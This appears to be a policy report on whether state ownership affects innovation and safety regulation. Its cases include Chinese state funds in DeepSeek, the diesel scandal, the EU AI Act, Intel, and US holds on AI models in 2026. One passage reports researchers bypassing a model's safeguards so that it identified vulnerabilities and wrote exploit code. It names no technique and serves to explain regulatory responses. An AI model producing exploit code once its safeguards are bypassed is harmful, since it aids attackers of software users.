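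The study addresses selection bias by comparing facilities of the same type and controlling for state, size, past violations and local incomes. Some doubt remains, since a city may own a waterworks because no company wanted it. In the air pollution comparison, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the study included all types of facility.

Later research on water pollution gives a more mixed picture. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, from the Institute for Policy & Social Research, summarises a study by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 2,515 large facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, did so less often. Government facilities also committed fewer violations after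 regulators punished them, while private ones showed no significant response. A state-owned AI developer might therefore obey a safety regulator better than a private one would, if the regulator was willing to act.

The deregulation of American nuclear power tested whether commercial pressure makes operators careless. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's nuclear plants moved from regulated prices to competitive markets. Hausman (2014) found that their safety did not get worse and may have improved, with fewer fires and unplanned changes in power. Hausman attributes this to the risk of lost profit, since an accident can shut a plant down and a plant selling into a competitive market loses a lot of profit while closed.

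*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected data and methods problems in this line of research and found much smaller effects, which disappeared when it excluded 2008 and 2009. Commercial pressure therefore seems to have made little difference in either direction. The paper compares plants with regulated and unregulated prices, so it is evidence about the profit motive and only indirectly about state ownership.

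Hausman also notes that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An AI developer has less reason to fear a shutdown, and it may keep earning money from a dangerous model unless a government can withdraw it.

### State-owned AI developers

Several governments own or control companies and institutes that build large AI models. None of these developers has built a model that matches the most capable ones of 2025 or 2026.

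| Developer | Owner | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon-H1 (2025), up to 34 billion parameters |
| Sber | Russian state, just over half | GigaChat, used mainly in Russia |
| China Telecom | Chinese central government | T1 (2025), 115 billion parameters |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model with 34 billion parameters |

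Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training. Having more of them does not guarantee a better model, but the differences give an idea of each developer's ambitions. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest Falcon-H1. A day later it ranked third on an independent index of model capability, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

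Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. China Telecom was further behind. In a July 2025 technical report, it said that its T1 model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, which were then 14 and 10 months old. OpenAI had already released much stronger models.

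The best case for blaming state ownership for slower innovation comes from China, where Moonshot and China Telecom both face American limits on chip exports. But China Telecom is mainly a phone company, while Moonshot's survival depends on its models. China Telecom also trained its large models on Chinese chips. In 2025 Beijing told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The rule depends on funding rather than ownership, so it can affect private companies too. It shows how a government can slow its own AI projects by using them to support its chipmakers.

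In Russia, private developers have done no better than the state-owned one. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models' answers, according to To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Since that was the best model from any Russian developer, Sber's ownership can't explain the gap. The article gives several other reasons:

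- Imports of the chips needed for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the invasion of Ukraine, because of sanctions.
- At least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and have not returned, by officials' own count.
- Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion.

The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that even leading private institutions in Russia now build on Chinese AI. Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) puts more weight on weak property rights and courts. Entrepreneurs who fear that officials will seize a successful company have good reason to build it abroad, as the founder of the search company Yandex did with Nebius, which now supplies computing power to Microsoft. On this account, a government can drive innovation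 away without owning the companies. Kiselev also describes GigaChat as a niche product, used particularly by the Russian state. State customers may keep using a model after better ones appear, much as two state-owned airlines kept Concorde flying.

Abu Dhabi's record is harder to explain by ownership alone, because TII's Falcon 180B led a widely used ranking of open models in 2023. TII has since concentrated on smaller models that do not compete for the lead, but it has continued to innovate. It reported that the largest Falcon-H1 matched some models with twice as many parameters.

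Access to chips may have influenced that choice, because the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the Emirates since 2023. In July 2026 it let the UAE government and approved companies buy them without licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). If TII can use the exemption and still does not build a frontier model, limited access to chips will be a less convincing explanation. HUMAIN was founded in 2025, so its record does not show much yet.

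### A slower developer in a race

These developers have not been especially careful either. TII signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 and promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. By December 2025 it had not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mistral AI, in which France's public investment bank has a minority stake, and the American company Inflection AI had not published one either. The 12 companies that had published frameworks included OpenAI, Anthropic and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. A framework does not prove that a company is careful, and a developer with weaker models has less need of one. Still, TII's slower progress has not led it to keep this promise sooner than its competitors.

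The evidence suggests that full state control would slow an American frontier developer, although politics, chips and talent may explain much of the effect. It gives little reason to expect that the developer would use the extra time for safety. A passive 5% stake would probably not slow research, but the experience of the banks suggests that it could encourage the company to take more risk if it made the company expect a rescue.

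If state ownership does slow innovation, it could make a race more dangerous, depending on which developer it slows. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 0.25, halving the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%. Slowing the laggard would lower the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, so public ownership that slowed them but not their competitors could raise the risk.

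## What China's state funds and special shares do in AI companies

China Telecom is unusual among Chinese AI developers because the state controls it. Most of the leading developers are private companies in which some part of the state holds a small stake. The state acquires these stakes through government guidance funds, which invest state money in industries that officials want to grow, and through special management shares, which bring a company almost no money but give the state a say in what it publishes. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in early 2025, took money from a central government fund in 2026. That stake is too small to finance the company or outvote its founder, so its purpose is harder to explain.

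### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is usually a limited partnership, in which a general partner chooses the investments and limited partners only contribute money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a government agency normally acts as general partner and so can veto investments. The agency's own contribution comes from taxes and land sales. The limited partners are often state-owned companies or state banks, whose money officials call "social capital". A fund that seems to have attracted outside investors may therefore contain little private money.

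The government that sets up a fund also sets its targets, usually for the industry, age and location of the companies it invests in. A city that puts 100 million yuan into a fund might require it to invest 150 million in local firms. In March 2025 the AI developer Zhipu raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks, which shows how eagerly cities compete for such companies.

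Beraja and colleagues counted 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in total capital by mid-2023. They estimate that the funds invested about as much each year as the United States spent on all its industrial policies. 73% of the money went into other funds first, so the researchers had to trace it through as many as four layers to reach the companies. Government funds now supply more than 80% of the money in China's market for shares in unlisted companies, according to Yue (2025) in *Balancing safety returns and local economic benefits*, so a Chinese start-up that wants to avoid state money altogether has few other sources.

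### Permission to lose money

Fear of blame can slow public agencies and also keep officials from funding risky start-ups. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of returning 15 times the investment and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The average return is 1.5 times the investment, so a fund that backs many such projects should do well. But an official whose superiors judge each project separately will probably have to explain a total loss, and may prefer a safer investment, such as a factory.

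On 7 January 2025 China's cabinet released guidelines meant to change this. The General Office of the State Council (2025) told governments to tolerate normal investment risk and not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It also encouraged them to excuse managers who had followed the rules and worked diligently. The provision sets no maximum loss. For funds that back young companies, governments may contribute a larger share of the money and wait longer before assessing results.

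Private venture capitalists work similarly, since they expect most of their companies to fail. But a private manager whose whole fund does badly will struggle to raise another, while Chinese governments are supposed to assess their funds mainly on whether they achieve policy goals. By that standard, a fund could lose money and still count as a success, much as the shipbuilding subsidies could.

Other parts of the guidelines tighten control. County governments generally need a higher government's approval before they can start a fund. No government may create one just to lure companies from elsewhere, and provinces must try to prevent duplicate investment. The General Office of the State Council also lets government departments appoint observers to funds and track their investments. Beijing evidently wanted more patient investment in risky technology but less duplication among cities.

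The guidelines responded to complaints that guidance funds had damaged the market they were supposed to help. Caixin's *Venture capital in China flounders as state takes over* (2025) describes a crisis in Chinese venture capital and blames it mainly on the funds' overwhelming influence. If that is right, some of the money the funds bring to AI replaces private money they drove away.

### A 1% share with a veto

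The Communist Party proposed special management shares in 2013 to keep control of state media organisations that were becoming businesses. The government later applied the idea to private internet companies. Most buyers of these companies' special shares have been firms linked to a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet.

| Company | Year | What the state-linked investor bought |
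|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 2020 | 1% of a Chinese subsidiary |
| ByteDance | 2021 | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 2023 | 1% of a digital media subsidiary |

Weibo, a social media company, received about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) from a state-linked investor, too little to affect its finances. In return, the investor could appoint one of the three directors of a Weibo subsidiary and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. A state-linked investor also gained one of three board seats at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.

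ByteDance and Alibaba are also among China's leading AI developers, but the special shares are in certain subsidiaries, not in the parent companies. Whether the rights extend to an AI model depends on which subsidiary operates it and what that subsidiary's articles of association say. The choice of subsidiaries and the veto over what Weibo publishes suggest that officials were thinking about news and video more than about speeding up AI research.

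### Which AI companies the funds chose

Beraja and colleagues counted $184 billion in government fund investments in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They identified AI firms by searching company registrations for terms that included "robotics", "automation" and "big data", so most of this money did not go to companies that train large language models. AI made up 23% of government funds' investment and 21% of private funds', so if the state was trying to favour AI, its funds did so only slightly more than profit-seeking investors.

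At the time of investment, the AI firms that private funds chose had produced three times as much software as those that government funds chose. Government-backed firms then grew faster, and their software output rose by around 500% by the end of 2023. Privately backed firms still produced more in total, which is possible because they started with more software.

This growth is evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money or hand it to friends. But officials could have picked firms that would have grown anyway, for example because they were about to receive government orders. The number of software products is also weak evidence of their quality. Beraja and colleagues present their results as descriptive and leave open whether the funds' contribution to innovation justified the cost.

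There are stronger signs that government money attracts private money. Of the AI firms that received both, about 71% got government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had arrived through another fund. They seem to have cared less about the cash than about the sign of official approval, which is valuable where a company's prospects depend on policies that outsiders find hard to predict.

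### Do private firms want the state as an investor?

An experiment from 2019 suggests that many Chinese fund managers would rather raise money from investors without government ties. For *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) worked with Zero2IPO, a company that introduces Chinese investment funds to investors. They asked 688 fund managers to each rate 20 invented investors from 1 to 10. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to find the managers real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers assigned government ties at random, so they could separate the managers' opinion of the state from their preference for large or Beijing-based investors.

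| Investor's tie | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Any government tie | −0.11 |
| Central government | −0.33 |
| Provincial government | −0.11 |
| Local government | +0.11, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

The average rating was about 6.4, so the dislike was mild. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a government tie. By the same conversion, avoiding the central government would be worth about $200 million. Managers did not show this dislike toward local governments, perhaps because those governments can offer young companies permits and tax breaks.

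The effect came entirely from managers of private funds and was strongest among those with the best results. In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in their decisions. The state may therefore find it hardest to invest with the managers who would use its money best, at least on terms that give it influence.

In a parallel survey, by contrast, 312 investors rated funds that already had government backers 0.65 points higher, a larger effect than any other feature had. This fits the finding that private investment follows government investment. A manager who dislikes having the state as an investor may still accept its money to attract other investors.

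The experiment studied investment fund managers, not AI developers, and took place before Beijing's 2020 crackdown on internet companies. But the reasoning also applies to AI developers. A developer will put up with interference if it badly needs cash or official approval, but can set its own terms if many investors want to fund it.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek was in the stronger position. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded its research through his hedge fund, and the company did not seek outside shareholders until April 2026. In June it completed a funding round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang reportedly contributed about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

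Company records are consistent with those figures. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that a partnership for outside investors received 8.52% of DeepSeek and the National AI Industry Investment Fund received 0.28%. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimates that the round valued DeepSeek at 320–350 billion yuan, based on what two listed companies disclosed about their own stakes. At that valuation, the outsiders' combined 8.8% would have cost 28–31 billion yuan, which leaves 20–23 billion for Liang. The national fund's stake would have cost 0.9–1 billion.

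Investors in the partnership reportedly have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national fund bought its shares directly and was reportedly the only new investor to keep its voting rights. Beijing set up the fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the state's main fund for the chip industry. The national fund supplied only about 2% of DeepSeek's round, and DeepSeek did not need the money, since it was able to raise the other 50 billion yuan elsewhere.

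With 0.28% of the votes, the fund cannot block a decision unless the shareholders' agreement gives it an undisclosed veto. But Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder attend meetings and ask to inspect the company's accounts. The fund may have wanted that access, and DeepSeek may have wanted a visible sign of central government approval.

Liang used the round to strengthen his position. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was still committed to pursuing AGI. Five-year funding without voting rights suits that aim because investors can't force the company to chase quick revenue, but it also means they can't force it to be more careful.

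### The second round

DeepSeek raised money again in the autumn, and much more of it came from the state than before. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan and gave a second partnership a 17.3% stake, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

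*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of that partnership, so readers can calculate how much of DeepSeek the state-linked investors indirectly own. The figure for the national fund assumes that it bought no more shares in the second round.

| Investor | Link to the state | Share of DeepSeek | Value in yuan | How it holds the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Central government fund | 0.23% | 1.4 billion | Directly |
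| China Mobile | State-owned | 1.3% | 8.1 billion | Partnership |
| CITIC Securities | State-owned largest shareholder | 1.3% | 8.1 billion | Partnership |
| Fund linked to China Life | State-owned insurer | 0.8% | 5.1 billion | Partnership |
| China Telecom | State-owned | 0.5% | 3.1 billion | Partnership |

The four investors in the partnership together have about 17 times as much at stake as the national fund. China Telecom now part-owns a competitor to its own AI models. State banks have an even more indirect interest in DeepSeek. 证券时报 found that several had invested in the first round through a national fund for environmental projects.

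Liang still controls DeepSeek. He owns about 67.42% of the company, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese law requires for major steps such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. He also owns 99% of the firm that manages the second partnership. If that firm votes the partnership's shares, Liang controls about 85% of the votes.

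DeepSeek could be choosy about its investors. A source told 杨 that one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to enter the partnership structure. Others asked for better terms through the funds they were investing with, but nearly all were told that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek also gave investors little information about itself. The private fund managers in the 2019 experiment feared interference from the state, but DeepSeek took a great deal of state-linked money without giving most of the investors behind it any formal means to interfere.

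### What the stakes have changed so far

The national fund became a DeepSeek shareholder in July 2026, and a comparison of the company before and after that date covers less than five months. The comparison can still rule out some explanations. Several habits that outsiders might attribute to state ownership began before the fund held its stake, so the stake does not explain how they began.

DeepSeek was already moving fast when it began to look for investors in April, the same month it released a preview of its V4 model. The new money should let it hire more people and buy more computing power, and it started a large recruitment drive soon after the first round. But Tencent, CATL and Liang would have supplied most of that money even without the national fund. American export controls also limit which chips DeepSeek can buy, however much money it has.

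The company had also been publishing its model weights since 2023, so state shareholders did not start that practice. They could one day restrict it if officials came to see a model as a strategic asset and objected to foreigners downloading it, although the government could forbid such downloads by regulation without owning any shares.

Rules from 2023 require every public chatbot in China to uphold "core socialist values", whoever owns it. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square when the company had no outside shareholders. Censorship does not depend on a special management share, though one may help officials check that a company obeys or settle a doubtful case before anything appears online.

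State investment could matter more for the choice of chips. Beijing already expects data centres built with state money to use Chinese chips, and the national fund's money came mainly from the state's chip fund. Investors linked to the chipmakers SMIC and GigaDevice also joined the second round, and would gain if DeepSeek made its models run well on Chinese hardware. But these investors have no votes, and any Chinese developer that can't rely on American supplies has a reason to make its models work well on Chinese hardware.

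It is hard to tell whether the shares affect how regulators treat these companies. In 2021, Chinese authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and the state-linked investor bought into its media subsidiary in 2023, when the wider crackdown was ending. The share may have been part of a quieter way to supervise the company. Just as possibly, officials eased the pressure because the economy was weak and would have done so without the share. DeepSeek may soon provide another case, since 杨 reports that it has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. A listing there needs the securities regulator's consent, which gives the state a stronger hold over DeepSeek than a 0.23% vote does.

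### Building champions or keeping control

China's guidance funds offer some support for the view that its state stakes are a way to build national champions. The General Office of the State Council says the funds' purpose includes solving "chokepoint" problems, meaning dependence on technology that foreigners could cut off. Many of DeepSeek's new investors also told people close to the deal that they wanted to support Chinese AI models. But the funds spread their money over thousands of firms, and DeepSeek, perhaps the most prominent candidate for a national champion, grew without them. State investors arrived after DeepSeek had already succeeded, whereas they usually come first in Chinese AI firms with both state and private backers.

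The special shares fit the other explanation, that the state wants political control. They cost almost nothing, they come with vetoes over content, and the buyers have ties to the censor. But officials designed them for media, so they are weak evidence of what the state wants from AI research.

The national fund's stake in DeepSeek probably serves to keep the central government informed and to show other investors that Beijing approves. The fund invested too little to build a national champion, at one billion yuan compared with 50 billion from other sources, and its 0.28% of the votes is too small a share for control. DeepSeek's valuation rose by about half between the two rounds, excluding the new money, but the fund's approval may have added little because demand for shares exceeded supply throughout.

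For the race between developers, the state-linked money in the partnerships may matter more than the national fund. It gives state companies and financial institutions a stake of over 24 billion yuan in DeepSeek's success, while the decisions stay with a founder who is determined to build AGI. Those shareholders could not vote to delay a model they thought dangerous. Chinese officials could still use their regulatory powers to order a delay, as they could at any company in the country, but doing so would cost several of the state's own companies money.

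## Do governments shield firms they part-own from safety rules?

A government that delays a product from a company it part-owns loses money on its own shares. Germany and France faced this conflict after 2015, when diesel cars from companies with government shareholders turned out to pollute far more than the law seemed to allow. Italy had to apply the same rules to a large carmaker in which it held no shares. The EU's negotiations over AI rules and the US government's handling of AI models in 2026 allow further comparisons, though in each comparison the governments differ in more than their shareholdings.

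### Diesel cars in Germany, France and Italy

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected when they were being tested in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Governments then tested other makers' diesels and found that many also polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory.

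Under the EU rules of the time, the country that had approved a car model decided whether it complied, and other member states had to accept the approval. Carmakers often sought approval at home, so the government responsible for ordering a recall was often the one with the most to lose from it.

| Company | Public shareholder at home | What the authorities at home did |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Lower Saxony, with 20% of the votes | Ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars within a month and later imposed a €1 billion fine |
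| Renault | French state, with 15–20% of the shares | Tested the cars, accepted a voluntary recall of 15,000 and later brought criminal charges |
| Fiat Chrysler | None | Rejected Germany's evidence that the cars broke the rules |

Germany was hardest on Volkswagen, the company with a public shareholder. In October 2015 its motor authority rejected Volkswagen's plan for voluntary repairs and ordered a compulsory recall. Daimler, in which no German government held a comparable stake, did not face a large compulsory recall until June 2018. But Volkswagen had confessed, which left officials little room to be lenient, while Daimler insisted that its software was legal.

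Volkswagen's government shareholder was the state of Lower Saxony, while the motor authority belonged to the federal government. In 2018, however, prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in Lower Saxony, fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went to the state's budget. The state owned about 12% of Volkswagen's capital, so as a shareholder it bore only about €120 million of the fine. An owner that collects a fine may have little financial reason to oppose it, but it receives no such payment when a product is delayed.

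Lower Saxony's part-ownership of Volkswagen gave the company unusual access to the state's premier, Stephan Weil, who sat on its supervisory board. In October 2015 he sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the emissions scandal before he delivered it to the state parliament. When the press reported this in 2017, he said he had wanted the company to check the facts and had kept his criticism in the speech.

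The best evidence of shielding comes from France. The state raised its holding in Renault from 15% to almost 20% in 2015 to win a shareholder vote, and it appointed the commission that tested French diesels. In July 2016 the *Financial Times* reported, citing members of the commission, that its published report had left out important details about Renault. One was that the filter in the Captur model cleaned itself much more intensively when the car was being prepared for a test. The environment minister, Ségolène Royal, denied hiding anything.

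Other parts of the French state were less protective. Anti-fraud investigators searched Renault's offices in January 2016 and passed their findings to prosecutors. In June 2021 investigating judges charged Renault with deception, which it denied. The same month they charged Volkswagen, in which France owned no stake. A ministry close to Renault may have been gentle with it, but the judges did not answer to that ministry and treated the two carmakers alike.

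The Italian government owned no shares in Fiat Chrysler, but it had factories and jobs to protect, and it defended the company at least as firmly as France defended Renault. German officials found in 2016 that the pollution controls in some Fiat models cut back after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official 20-minute test. Italy's transport ministry replied that the cars contained no illegal device. The European Commission tried to mediate, then began legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017 for failing to enforce the rules. In 2019, Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay about $800 million to settle similar accusations in the United States without admitting wrongdoing.

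Governments also negotiated the pollution limits. In October 2015, five weeks after the scandal broke, EU members agreed that new diesels could emit 2.1 times the legal limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in a new road test from 2017, and 1.5 times from 2020. The Commission had suggested smaller allowances. The Netherlands, which had no large carmaker, opposed the deal as too weak.

Two years earlier, Germany had held up an EU limit on carbon dioxide from cars, largely for the benefit of BMW and Daimler, and the full limit took effect in 2021 instead of 2020. Neither company had a German government among its main shareholders. Having a big domestic car industry therefore predicts a government's position on limits better than owning part of a carmaker does. But the comparison with Italy cannot rule out that France's stake made it more protective than it would otherwise have been.

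### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

In November 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk of each use. The European Parliament also wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued mainly that untested rules could stop European companies from catching up with American ones.

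France had a small financial interest in the outcome. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, had joined the first funding round of the Paris developer Mistral AI in June 2023. The round raised €105 million from more than a dozen investors, so the bank's share was at most a modest sum for the French state. Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, announced a much larger round that November. The investors it named included Bosch and SAP but not the German federal government. Italy had no developer of similar prominence.

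Three governments took the same position, although only France is known to have had a stake in a company that stood to benefit. But France held out longest, accepting the final text only in February 2024. Mistral also had a personal connection to the French government through Cédric O, its adviser and shareholder, who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022. O campaigned publicly against strict rules for models, which he could have done whether or not Bpifrance had invested.

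The final law set binding requirements instead of relying on codes of conduct, as the three governments had wanted. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also prepare technical documents, unless they release the model openly and it poses no systemic risk. This exception helped Mistral and the American company Meta, which both released many of their models openly.

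The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could create across the EU;
- report serious incidents; and
- protect the model against theft and cyberattacks.

A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral got no exemption of its own. The argument about protecting a European company looked weaker a few weeks later, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

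Pressure to delay the law returned in 2025. Mistral joined Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and dozens of other companies in asking for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapped. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. In November 2025 France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission proposed delaying these rules by up to 16 months because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

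That proposal did not change the start date for general-purpose model duties, which had applied since August 2025. If France was trying to protect Bpifrance's investment, it pushed for relief that mostly benefited other companies. Mistral could still have gained indirectly, because some of the businesses it sells models to would use them in high-risk ways.

### Two AI models held back in 2026

The US government owned no part of Anthropic or OpenAI when it held back both companies' newest models in June 2026, so its actions show what this administration was willing to do as a regulator without a stake.

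Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later the US government sent a letter ordering the company to deny both to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

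The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight, since every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also said it supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent process.

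The administration wanted the models back on the market even as it restricted them. David Sacks wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible", in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick said that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

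OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT‑5.6 Sol in advance and, at the government's request, limited the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI objected that this process should not become the norm. Government experts ran more tests, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

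| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a binding export-control order | Asked for a limited release |
| When | Three days after release | Before public release |
| Concern | A reported way around the safeguards | Possible cybersecurity risks |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first, then some American organisations | A small group of partners |
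| Time until wide access | 19 days | 13 days |

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. It asked developers to submit their most powerful models voluntarily 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. But the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a government request as optional.

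News of OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake came on 2 July, during the limited release, and the government cleared the model five days later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) linked the talks to growing political pressure. But OpenAI had been promoting some form of public ownership since April, well before the delay, and Anthropic got its models back without offering any shares. Both facts weaken the suspicion, raised by the timing, that OpenAI offered the stake to get its model cleared.

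The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but a future government stake is only one possible reason. OpenAI had consulted officials before the launch, and nobody had publicly reported a way around its safeguards. The president had also quarrelled with Anthropic.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would have given the government little direct reason to avoid a delay this short. Even if the limited release had cost OpenAI all its revenue for 13 days, it would have lost about $1.8 billion, based on the $50 billion annual rate it reached later in 2026. The government's 5% share of that would have been about $90 million. The real loss was much smaller because OpenAI kept selling its older models. A longer ban, or a fall in the share price that investors expected to last, could cost the government billions.

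These episodes count against the idea that rivalry with China always makes officials push for speed. But the worry was that hackers or foreign states might misuse the models, a danger that national security officials already take seriously. Nobody had to choose between protecting a profitable American product and preventing a risk such as losing control of an AI system, which would not help a rival. An administration might act quickly against misuse and ignore loss of control, whether or not the government owned shares in the developer.

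### How the government has treated Intel

Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Lutnick promised that the government had no intention of meddling in Intel's business. Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that officials were already offering political help as part of the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel to consider the value of having the administration's support, including with customers. He also warned Intel's finance chief not to treat the offer as a negotiation. The directors thought the terms unattractive but approved them two days later. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won improvements. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

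The administration did later help Intel find customers. It encouraged Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to work with the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026). Apple won an exemption from the planned chip tariff after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump announced that Apple would use Intel to make chips. Intel badly needed the business, since its division that makes chips for other companies had lost $10.4 billion over four quarters.

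Intel's shares rose 11% on the day of the announcement, taking the company's value to about $670 billion, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). The rise added roughly $66 billion to Intel's value, and so more than $6 billion to the government's 10% stake. Trump used the occasion to say he had made the country over $60 billion. An analyst quoted by Axios expected any first order to involve small numbers of less important chips.

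*The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) describes similar favours elsewhere. Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute and opposed the Intel deal from the start, cites Cato's count of 31 federal equity deals by August 2026. In one of them, the Pentagon invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, which received two very large missile contracts three months later. The Pentagon may have invested because it already planned to buy more missiles, in which case the stake did not cause the orders.

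Lincicome also calculates that Intel would be worth $268 billion less if its shares had grown only as fast as the wider chip industry. He accepts that better management explains some of the difference, but attributes a good part to investors' belief in political backing. If he is right, this belief makes strict regulation more expensive for the government, because a decision against Intel would both reduce its expected profits and make investors doubt the backing they had paid for. The shares can fall quickly, as they did between June and August, when they lost almost 40%.

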